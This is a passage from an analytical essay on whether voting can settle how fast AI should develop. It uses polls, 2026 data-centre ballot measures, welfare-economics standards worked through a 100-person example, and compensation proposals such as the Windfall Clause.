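A person whose own rating was one level higher was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote for president. If a tenth of the voters in her state moved from the low ratings to the high ones, she was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote. People who had voted for president were also more likely to leave the congressional part of the ballot blank if the voters in their district were well informed. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain this, because they were already there. The effect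 was no weaker in general elections than in party primaries, which suggests to McMurray that this trust extends across party lines.

The ratings could produce this pattern without any trust. If an interviewer in one state generously gives a 4 to everybody who would get a 3 elsewhere, the people she rates 4 will know less than people rated 4 in other states, so they will vote less, and the state will also appear to be full of well-informed people. McMurray expects errors in the ratings to hide the effect, but errors of this kind would make it appear where there is none. His results with age and education help address this problem, because the pattern was similar and interviewers can't be generous about those measures. He found no clear pattern with income, which he takes to mean that income is a poor measure of what people know.

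Other explanations are possible. Campaigns may pay less attention to people without degrees in states with many graduates. Someone who expects well-informed opponents to win may give up and stay home. McMurray accepts that something he didn't measure could be responsible, and suggests following people who move from one state to another.

Even if he is right, people may trust their neighbours on most subjects but not on AI. A translator who knows little about politics might let better-informed people choose a senator but still insist on voting on whether to pause AI, especially if the best-informed people work for AI companies.

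### Personal finances and the national economy

Political scientists call voters sociotropic if they judge a government by how the country is doing instead of by their own finances. Around 1980 Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' opinions of the national economy predicted their votes for Congress much better than changes in their own finances did. Many later studies found similar results.

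This is weaker evidence of public spirit than it seems. Kinder and Kiewiet pointed out that a selfish voter might watch the national economy too, because it can show how well the government is likely to look after her. In 1983 the political scientist Gerald Kramer added that most changes in a person's income have nothing to do with the government. Even a selfish translator has no reason to vote differently if she loses money because she is ill or her main client went bankrupt.

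Self-interest is easier to detect when a policy places an obvious and immediate burden on particular people. In 1989 Donald Green and Ann Gerken found that smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and limits on smoking. A pause in AI development would burden engineers at AI companies in a somewhat similar way. Most other people may have little choice but to judge a pause by what they think it would do to the country.

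### Seeing other people's gains as losses

People's beliefs about the country can include whether interests conflict. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked 20,400 Americans whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. They asked separately about citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade with each other, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. People who said yes to one question tended to say yes to the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single index.

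People who scored higher on the index were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and limits on immigration. The index helps explain why some groups seem to vote against their own interest. White, rural and older Americans tend to oppose redistribution even though they would gain from it, while urban and younger Americans tend to support it even though they would lose. In data from 72 countries, people who grew up during faster economic growth thought less in zero-sum terms, but growth during someone's childhood is weak evidence of how a policy would affect them now.

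In Ali, Mihm and Siga's model, voters grow suspicious of a particular policy because other people support it. Chinoy and colleagues measured a much more general outlook, and it is hard to say how it would affect people's opinions on AI. Someone who thinks the rich get richer at the expense of the poor may want to slow AI to protect workers. But if she also thinks one country's gain is another's loss, she may want the United States to beat China and so oppose slowing AI.

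### Polls on regulating and slowing AI

Polls on AI offer a more direct test because researchers can compare the answers of people with different stakes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". Support was strong in every country, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa. The table compares these results with the answers one would expect from people's interests if regulation meant slowing AI.

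| | Who has more reason to slow AI | Who supports regulation more |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The young, in Bostrom's models | The old |
| Income | The rich, in Jones's model | The rich |
| Occupation | Workers whom AI could replace | No significant difference |

Sex and political ideology made no significant difference either. Lundgren and Tallberg think the result for occupation may mean that people in every kind of job share the same worries about AI. That result is the best sign in their data that people are not simply protecting their own jobs. But a broad occupational group can include both translators and people whose work AI hardly affects. Someone can also want AI companies to follow rules on privacy or fraud without wanting them to slow down.

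In the survey's second part, people chose between pairs of imaginary policies. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was weaker among people with high incomes, high levels of education, and professional or managerial jobs. They may own more shares in AI companies, but they may also have different beliefs about the danger. In five of the countries, people preferred international to national regulation. The exceptions were the United States and China, which have the most to lose by giving up control. This looks like national self-interest, although Americans had no clear preference either way.

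People who expected AI to affect them personally favored safety more. This could reflect self-interest too, or it could be that people who worry about AI in general may also expect it to affect their own lives.

A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used an earlier American survey to study support for policies that slow AI down. It found more support among people who thought AI was riskier and less among people who trusted AI companies. These results suggest that beliefs matter, but they don't show where the beliefs came from. For example, an engineer who would lose her job in a pause may find it easier to trust her employer.

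Researchers who measure people's stakes by income or occupation may also miss what people value about their work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from his employer, Google DeepMind. Only 26 percent of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared more about purpose, company or status, and among them, expecting AI to harm jobs in their own industry was associated with a larger rise in political pessimism than among workers who mainly valued pay and benefits. A translator with plenty of savings might therefore vote for a pause so she can keep doing work she loves, which is as much a personal interest as her salary.

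Pessimism about politics is not the same as support for slowing AI, and some people may be pessimistic about both their jobs and politics because they are pessimistic in general. To deal with this problem, researchers could run an experiment in which they tell all participants that AI will replace a million workers, but tell a randomly chosen half that translators will be among them and the other half that they won't. If translators in the first group supported a pause more than those in the second, self-interest would probably explain the difference, because both groups would have the same forecast for the country.

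### Data centres on the ballot

In 2026, many Americans voted on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. By 13 November they had decided 47 measures, and 46 of the results limited data-centre development, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. The measures that passed on 3 November included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

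These votes were on data centre measures, so they aren't direct evidence of overwhelming support for slowing AI. Data centres can bring a town jobs and tax revenue, but residents worry about noise, water, land and the electricity supply, as Trapnell (2026) explains in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. People everywhere can use the AI that runs in them. Suppose a data centre would bring a town $1 million a year, cost its residents $3 million in noise and higher bills, and be worth $10 million to people elsewhere. Residents who vote for their own interest would reject it, even though the total net gain is $8 million.

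A resident who wants AI to develop as fast as possible might also vote for a local ban, because she expects the company to build elsewhere. For the same reason, a resident who wants to slow AI might think a local ban achieves nothing.

In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Hayes (2026) reports in *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers* that the campaign began after a developer proposed replacing an office building with a large data centre. According to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, the case put to voters was about air quality, drinking water, health, and electricity and water rates. These affect residents similarly, so the shared-interest assumption is more plausible for this vote than for a vote on AI's pace. If the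 assumption holds, the 88 percent majority is good evidence that the ban was better for Monterey Park, but not that it was better for people elsewhere.

The one exception on 3 November was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Its mayor signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company Applied Digital in July 2025, and its council approved a large data centre for the company that September. In an interview for *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Michael Swartz, the measure's leading supporter, said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. He and his neighbours then proposed requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written reasons before the city could approve large industrial projects. Voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105.

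Someone in Harwood who disliked data centres could still have voted no on the measure. It would not have affected the existing project, it would have covered other industries too, and the mayor said that the reviews would cost too much for such a small city. State officials do say that data centres bring in property tax, as Carmenaty (2026) reports in *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers*, but the vote doesn't show that residents liked the one they had seen up close.

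Voters may also have misunderstood the measure. The mayor opposed it, and the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for leaflets against it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) quotes Swartz as saying that he would probably have voted no if he had read only the official summary on the ballot. He has an obvious reason to blame the summary for his defeat, but the three-to-one margin doesn't show that he is wrong, because if the summary misled everyone in the same way, their errors would not have cancelled out.

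Port Washington in Wisconsin also had a data centre project under way when its residents voted in April on limits for future ones. They approved the limits by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), so an existing project can't explain Harwood's result by itself. The wording, the campaign and the cost of the reviews could each help explain the difference.

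Data centres also featured in the midterm elections for Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made them central to his Senate campaign, called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. His victory is harder to interpret than any of the ballot measure results, because his voters were also choosing a party and many other policies.

### What 71 percent could mean

In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Support for this ban is closer to a vote on AI's pace than support for a local ban is, because a company could not avoid it by moving to the next town. The poll also included people with no data centre nearby, though they may worry about their own electricity bills.

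To find out what the 71 percent believe about the common good, one would have to remove the answers that people gave out of self-interest. Let *V* be the share who support the ban, *m* the share who would gain from it, and *c* the share who answer according to the common good. If everyone else knows and follows their own interest, and the two kinds of people are otherwise alike, support among those who consider the common good is

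$$b=\frac{V-(1-c)\,m}{c}$$

The table assumes that half of Ohioans answered according to the common good.

| Share who would gain from the ban | Support among those who considered the common good |
|---|---|
| 60% | 82% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 95% | 47% |

In the last row, most people who considered the common good opposed the ban, although 71 percent of people overall supported it. Neither the poll nor the ballot measure results give the numbers needed to choose between the rows.

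A survey could come closer to an answer by asking each person whether the ban would be better for her, whether it would be better for Ohio, and how she would vote. People who give the same answer to the first two questions reveal nothing about their motives. The useful responses come from people whose answers differ, such as a construction worker who thinks the ban would mean less work for him but be good for the state. If most people like him would vote for the ban, and most people who think it would be good for them but bad for the state would vote against it, the vote would reflect beliefs about Ohio's interests more than personal gain.

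## Can one answer be right for all groups taken together?

Someone who votes for what is good for Ohio, or for the world, still has to decide what that means when a policy helps some people and harms others. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, which conflict even in very simple cases.

Suppose 100 people must choose between slow and fast AI, and everybody knows what each option would do to them. The numbers measure welfare, not money.

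| Group | People | Welfare if AI is slow | Welfare if AI is fast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 55 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Others | 35 | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Owners | 10 | 50 | 70 | +20 |

Slowing AI is in the majority's interest, because 55 people lose from fast AI. But fast AI raises total welfare from 1,750 to 1,945.

### Tests for winners and losers

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Neither fast AI nor slow AI is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the workers lose from fast AI and everyone else loses from slow AI. The test is appealing because nobody can object to a change that passes it, but it hardly ever settles anything, since a policy that affects millions of people will almost always hurt some of them. Treating failure as a reason to leave things alone doesn't help either, because that would protect whichever policy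 was already in place, whether a pause or a race.

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do so. Under fast AI, the owners and others gain 305 in total and the workers lose 110. If people could transfer welfare like money, the winners could make up the workers' losses and keep 195, so fast AI passes. One objection is that a worker who loses 2 and receives no compensation is still worse off.

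Economists usually measure gains and losses in money when they apply the test, which can change the answer. Suppose the figures were thousands of dollars, and each dollar was worth three times as much to an exposed worker as to anyone else. Fast AI would still pass the test, but it would lower total welfare, because the workers' losses would count for 330 against gains of 305.

### Why add up welfare?

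Utilitarians choose the option with the highest total welfare, which here is fast AI. But without the ten owners, who are already the best off, fast AI would lower the total by 5, so the case for speed depends entirely on their gains.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for adding up welfare anyway. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace them to two papers from 1953 and 1955. One argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people. Going from slow to fast AI changes her expected welfare by

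$$0.55\times(-2)+0.35\times 3+0.10\times 20=1.95$$

If she wants the highest expected welfare, she chooses fast AI. Her calculation is just the total of 195 divided by 100.

Harsanyi's other main argument doesn't rely on an imaginary observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people sharing fruit, but the same steps apply to the translator and the patient. Suppose a coin toss decides what they get. In the "together" lottery, the translator keeps her job and the patient gets his medicine on heads, and neither happens on tails. In the "either-or" lottery, only the translator benefits on heads and only the patient does on tails.

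Both people have a 50 percent chance of benefiting in either lottery, so neither has a reason to prefer one to the other. Harsanyi assumed that if two lotteries are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. He also assumed that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It follows that

$$\tfrac12V(\text{both})+\tfrac12V(\text{neither})=\tfrac12V(\text{job})+\tfrac12V(\text{medicine})$$

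If the outcome where neither person benefits has a value of 0, the value of the outcome where both benefit is the value of the job plus the value of the medicine, so benefits to different people add up.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the assumption about lotteries. Each person's chances are the same in both lotteries, but she might think the together lottery better because it always leaves the translator and the patient in the same position, while the either-or lottery always leaves one worse off than the other.

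Amartya Sen, another economist, objected on different grounds. He argued that Harsanyi's theorem shows that some quantity adds up across people, but not that this quantity is welfare. The theorem's numbers come from comparing gambles, and each further gain in welfare might raise them by less. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. They think it matters because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. If people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, society should add up welfare, but if they should be cautious, society should give more weight to the worse off, a view called prioritarianism.

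The table applies this to the 100 people. The middle column shows the level of certain welfare that is as good as an even chance of 10 or 40. Maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcome, is the most cautious rule possible.

| What to add up or compare | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 25 | Fast AI |
| Square roots of welfare | 22.5 | Fast AI |
| Logarithms of welfare | 20 | Slow AI |
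| Worst outcome only (maximin) | 10 | Slow AI |

Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about slowing AI because one is slightly more cautious than the other. If we simply count the workers' losses more heavily than everyone else's gains, slowing is better when the losses count more than 305/110 (about 2.8) times as much.

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, even after accounting for the fact that a dollar usually does more for a poor person. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help him as much as it would help someone poor, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

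The main difficulty with prioritarianism is choosing how much extra weight to give the worse off. People's attitudes to risk are only a rough guide. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. They may refuse because they are cautious about risking their welfare, which would support the extra weight. Or they may think that later years would add less to their welfare, in which case even someone neutral about risk would refuse.

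Welfare is also hard to measure. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one condition would be as good as a year in another. If the translator thinks three years in a different job would be as good as two years of translating, the different job scores two thirds as high as translating. This method assumes that welfare adds up over a lifetime. Another method is to ask how many people in one condition matter as much as one person in another, but that assumes welfare adds up across people, which is the point in dispute.

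### Rawls's veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. In *Justice as Fairness*, people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or even what they want from life. Harsanyi's observer treats every position as equally likely, but Rawls gave his people no probabilities. He argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In the example, the worst-off people have 10 if AI is slow and 8 if it is fast, so maximin favours slowing.

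It does not always favour slowing. If the 35 others were untreated patients whose welfare was 5 with slow AI and 8 with fast AI, the worst-off people would do better with fast AI.

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational because it ignores everything except the worst outcome. Suppose one lottery pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1. Maximin requires choosing the second because its worst outcome is one cent better. In the same way, it would require slowing AI if fast AI reduced each worker's welfare by 0.01 and doubled everyone else's.

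Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a bad rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that he thought it made sense only when the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the guaranteed minimum is good enough that people care little about having more, and the alternatives carry outcomes that nobody could accept. He later said that the uncertainty mattered less than the other two conditions. Taking the safe lottery would make sense if one needed the cent to stay alive.

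A worker who falls from 10 to 8 probably hasn't reached an unacceptable position unless 8 means destitution. Rawls also meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not individual policies, and he used maximin mainly to defend basic liberties and fair opportunities. His argument therefore gives stronger support to a pause that prevents permanent servitude than to one that protects translators' pay.

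Maximin's implications are less clear when lives are at stake. The worst outcome of fast AI might be death in a catastrophe, and the worst outcome of slow AI might be death from a disease that fast AI would have cured. If these are equally bad for the person who dies, maximin gives no reason to prefer either fast or slow AI.

### The person with the strongest complaint

Rawls also based an argument on what people can honestly promise to accept. He thought those at the bottom would find it very hard to support a society that made them worse off so that richer people could have more. Choosing fast AI would mean asking the workers to accept a fall from 10 to 8 while the owners rose from 50 to 70.

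Contractualists, of whom the philosopher T. M. Scanlon is the best known, take this idea further by holding that a policy must be justifiable to each person separately. This means that many small gains to other people can't simply outweigh one person's serious loss. On a simple version of this view, each person's complaint against an option is as large as her loss from it, and the right option is the one that makes the largest complaint as small as possible.

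That version favours fast AI. A worker can complain of losing 2 if AI is fast, but an owner can complain of losing 20 if it is slowed. Slowing wins only if a worker's complaint counts more than ten times as much as an owner's because the worker is worse off. Scanlon does allow how badly off people are to affect the weight of their complaints, but it is hard to say by how much.

The answer depends on which option counts as the starting point. One could say the owner loses nothing, because he never had the extra 20. But if AI is already developing quickly, a pause takes away something the owners reasonably expected, while the workers have no slow AI to lose. The simple version also ignores how many people are affected, so it would still favor the owner if a million workers each lost 2.

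### Adding danger to the example

So far the example leaves out catastrophe. Let *L* be each person's expected loss of welfare from the extra danger of fast AI. A worker then loses 2 + *L* from fast AI, and an owner gains 20 − *L*. The total effect of fast AI is 195 − 100*L*.

| Standard | Favours slowing if |
|---|---|
| Majority interest | *L* is zero or more |
| Maximin | *L* is zero or more |
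| Total welfare, counting workers double | *L* exceeds 0.55 |
| Total welfare | *L* exceeds 1.95 |
| Smallest largest complaint | *L* exceeds 9 |
| Everyone's own interest | *L* exceeds 20 |

Slowing has the higher total once *L* passes 1.95, but 45 people would still do better with fast AI. The 35 of them who aren't owners do better with slowing once *L* passes 3, and the owners do once it passes 20. If a catastrophe would be equally bad for everyone, the risk at which everyone does better with slowing is therefore about ten times the risk at which slowing has the higher total, for example 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

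The gap is smaller if people lose everything they have in a catastrophe, because the owners have more to lose. Slowing then has the higher total if the extra risk exceeds 10 percent, and it is also better for the owners if the extra risk exceeds 29 percent.

A single answer can therefore be right for the whole group even when its members' interests conflict. If *L* is 10, slowing is right by every standard in the table except unanimity, and only ten people would be better off without it. An owner who accepted the facts and cared about everyone's welfare could vote for slowing against his own interest, whichever of the other standards he believed in.

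### Does Condorcet's theorem survive?

If one answer is correct for the whole group, voters may be able to find it. Suppose a ballot asks whether fast AI would raise the total welfare of the population. A worker and an owner who both answer yes agree on a factual question, even though only the owner gains. Condorcet's theorem can then apply despite their conflicting interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems defends this kind of reply. When a parliament decides whether to spend more on health, the right choice depends on both what is valuable and what the money would do. The entry argues that the problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it has no correct answer. In a presidential election, voters might be judging which candidate would best serve the public good, or which would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Once the question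 is settled, the theorem applies in principle. It doesn't require universal moral truths, because a standard that a society agreed on before the decision would be enough.

"Should we slow AI?" is ambiguous in this way. If *L* is zero, the correct answer is no by total welfare and yes by maximin. Naming the standard on the ballot would remove the ambiguity, but voters would then have to answer by that standard rather than by how slowing AI would affect their own pay.

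Voters would also need to be right more often than not. Suppose a large electorate has the same proportions as the 100 people, and *L* is still zero. If each voter looks at one person, perhaps herself, and assumes that everyone else is affected in the same direction, 55 percent will think fast AI lowers total welfare. Competence is then 0.45, so the majority in a large vote is almost always wrong.

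Voters do better if they take the size of gains and losses into account. Suppose each voter knows how fast AI would affect three randomly chosen people, and adds up the effects. She gets a positive total if at least one of the three is an owner (27 percent probability), or if none is an owner but at least two are among the others (24.5 percent), so her competence is about 0.52. A majority of 1,001 such voters would be right about 84 percent of the time, and a national majority would almost always be right. But real voters don't meet people at random. Workers mostly know other workers, and most people don't know anyone who owns much of an AI company.

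### When voters have different standards

Even if everyone votes for the common good, some people may judge it by total welfare and others by the position of the worst off. Goodin and Spiekermann's 2018 book treats differing values and differing interests in separate chapters, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose that *L* is zero, that 60 percent of voters use total welfare and 40 percent use maximin, and that all have competence 0.6 by their own standard. If fast AI is right by total welfare and wrong by maximin, it wins with 52 percent. The vote finds the answer that is right by the more popular standard, but it is no evidence that this standard is the better one.

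If *L* is 10 instead, both standards favour slowing, which gets 60 percent. Everyone's judgment now counts towards the same answer, so voters can pool what they know without first agreeing on whether to care about the total or the worst off. This makes Condorcet's theorem more useful for a vote on serious danger than for one on jobs and prices, provided people vote for the common good.

Voting first on which standard to use would reproduce the remaining disagreement, because the workers would do best under maximin and the owners under total welfare. Rawls's veil of ignorance would prevent this if people really didn't know which group they were in.

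### Science for the facts, the public for the weights

A more practical proposal is for scientists to estimate how dangerous fast AI is and whom it would affect, and for the public to decide how much each group's gains and losses should count. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) comes close to this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong "public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

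The scientific condition includes a value judgment. Suppose scientists agree that *L* is 1. Fast AI is then safe enough if everyone's welfare counts equally, but not if the workers' welfare counts double, and no experiment could show which weighting is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who signed the statement, makes a similar point in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level because not building it has large downsides too. The acceptable level depends on how one weighs those downsides.

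The wording also matters. A later campaign declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely, whereas the wording in the original was "will". A scientist might accept that a careful team could build it safely and still doubt that the leading companies would.

Public buy-in is ambiguous in another way. Even if fast AI posed no danger, only 45 of the 100 people would gain from it. If people judge by their own interest, a majority will never support it, even though it has the higher total. Requiring buy-in therefore gives the workers a veto, which they could use to demand a share of the gains. Some signatories wanted something like this. *The perpetual technological cage* says its author signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. A scientific finding that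 superintelligence was safe would not answer that concern.

The institute also published a poll of Americans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. These people may think the danger is high, or that even a small danger isn't worth the benefits, so the figure combines beliefs about the danger with judgments about how to weigh it against the benefits. Only 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that doesn't follow, because the 95 percent could include people who were undecided or wanted fast development with some rules.

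The statement's signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. People with such different values might well agree if they all think the danger is great, as the standards do when *L* is 10. Or they might have agreed only because the statement leaves so much unspecified. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign, and he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety. Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a statement of principle, but a law would have to set an acceptable level of risk.

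Requiring both conditions also favours delay. Suppose that when superintelligence is worth building, scientists recognise this 80 percent of the time and the public 70 percent of the time. When it isn't, scientists wrongly approve 10 percent of the time and the public 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who must approve | Wrongly approves | Wrongly delays |
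|---|---|---|
| Scientists only | 10% | 20% |
| Scientists and the public | 2% | 44% |

The second rule is better if a wrong approval could kill everyone and a wrong delay lasts only until the next vote, but it looks worse to a patient who may not live until that vote.

A clearer division of work would have scientists estimate the extra risk and each group's gains and losses, without saying whether the result was "safe". Before seeing the estimates, the public would say how much risk it would accept for a given benefit, and how much more a loss should count if it falls on someone badly off. Settling these weights first would stop people from choosing them to suit the findings. This would work best for effects that nobody can yet predict, such as who will need a medicine in ten years. It would work less well for job losses, because a translator, for example, already has a good idea of which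 weights would protect her job.

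## Can compensation make the interests agree?

The translator would have less reason to pick weights that protect her job if somebody compensated her for her losses. In the example of the 100 people, fast AI passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the winners could afford to compensate every exposed worker. If they actually do, everyone can be better off.

Suppose each of the 10 owners pays a levy of 15, and the 55 workers share the proceeds. Each worker receives 150/55, or about 2.7, which more than covers her loss of 2. Fast AI now makes each worker better off by 0.7, each owner by 5 and each of the 35 others by 3. It has become a Pareto improvement, so all 100 would vote for it if they knew the facts, and the shared-interest assumption holds again. (This again treats welfare as transferable. If a dollar does more for a worker than for an owner, compensation costs the owners less.)

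Compensation also narrows the disagreement when fast AI is dangerous. The table shows how large *L*, each person's expected loss from the extra danger, must be for each group to prefer slowing.

| Payments | Workers prefer slowing | Others prefer slowing | Owners prefer slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | Above 3 | Above 20 |
| Levy of 15 on each owner | Above 0.7 | Above 3 | Above 5 |
| Equal gains for everyone | Above 1.95 | Above 1.95 | Above 1.95 |

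To equalize the gains, each owner would pay 18.05, each of the others would pay 1.05, and each worker would receive 3.95. Everyone would then gain 1.95 from fast AI before counting the danger. Slowing would be better both for each person and for total welfare when *L* exceeds 1.95, so Condorcet's theorem would apply even if every voter were selfish.

However, a majority vote doesn't require the winners to compensate everyone who loses. Fast AI already has 45 votes and needs only six more. Paying six workers slightly more than 2 each would cost the owners about 12, while covering the losses of all 55 would cost 110.

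### Paying those who lose from a slowdown

Payment can also run the other way. If *L* is 10, slowing is better for everyone except the owners, who each lose 10. The 35 others each gain 7, so they could each pay 3, which is enough to give every owner 10.5. All 100 people would then prefer slowing. Such payments can work whenever *L* exceeds 1.95.

Many people would object to paying the richest tenth of the population to stop endangering everyone else. Such payments could also encourage other companies to start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop. Patients waiting for a medicine have a better claim to compensation, and a government that slowed AI could compensate them by spending more on medical research.

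### Will the winners pay?

Suppose the workers think the levy will reach them only with probability *p*. Fast AI is in their interest if

$$\frac{150}{55}\,p>2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.73$$

At 70 percent, the workers still prefer slowing, although the promised sum exceeds their loss. Even if the owners promised their entire gain of 20, the workers would need to think the promise more than 55 percent likely to be kept. But six trusting workers are again enough to give fast AI a majority, so the owners can win the vote with a promise that most workers don't believe.

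The workers have good reason to doubt that the owners will pay, because they can refuse fast AI only before the vote. Afterwards the owners already have the gains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. An owner who has promised 15 will keep paying only if refusing would cost him more. Dockworkers can press him to pay by threatening another strike, but the same threat from translators has no force if nobody needs their work.

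In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) extend this worry to whole societies. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed literate workers in cities, and those workers could organise strikes. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the machines' owners nothing, and a government might stop supporting people whose labour had become almost worthless.

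Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other people's taxes, and this could continue after labour lost its value. But the precedent is only partly reassuring, because most taxpayers expect to collect a pension themselves one day, while people who own many robots don't expect to need support for displaced workers.

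Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the rich a more selfish reason to pay. He told billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). This warning is persuasive only while the public could still impose a tax.

Ownership gives people a firmer claim than a promised income. Under a universal basic income, citizens depend on the government to keep taxing companies and paying out the money. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares, so it can vote and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens directly. At the extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines with an off switch, which would restore something like the power to strike. They admit that this sounds "cartoonish" and could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure.

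Each of these arrangements is easier to secure in advance. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that commitments between humans and AI systems work best if the weaker side makes them while it still has leverage. The same reasoning favours giving workers their shares before the vote on fast AI. Advanced AI might later make promises easier to enforce, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, but it could also concentrate power among people who have no reason to make promises.

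### The Windfall Clause

In the best-known scheme of this kind, AI companies would promise to donate part of any extraordinary profits, and would do so before knowing which of them would earn such profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes donation rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of world output.

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
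|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion in all. For a company that had a 1 percent chance in 2019 of earning that much, they estimate that the expected cost of signing would be about $650 million in present value. They argue that American law would allow a company to sign, because courts judge a donation by what it was likely to cost when the company promised it.

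The donation in the example is just under 10 percent of profits, but in the case of the 100 people, the workers need 55 percent of the owners' gains to break even. The clause could never provide that much, since even a company with profits equal to world output would owe less than 47 percent.

Some critics would prefer that governments tax these profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs the consent of companies rather than political majorities, and it can send money abroad. They also worry that a company would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. Signing the clause costs a company little because it is unlikely to earn such profits, but a company that did earn them could gain hundreds of billions of dollars by escaping the clause.

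No leading developer appears to have signed. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, before any investor had come close to it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit instead received 26 percent of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but the company doesn't say how much.

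The nonprofit's stake is large and legally defined, but Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profits. Exchanging those rights for the stake particularly weakened its claim to an enormous windfall, which people who lost their livelihoods to AI would most need it to share. The old promise did not last, but it had some force, since revising it took nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

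### Public wealth funds

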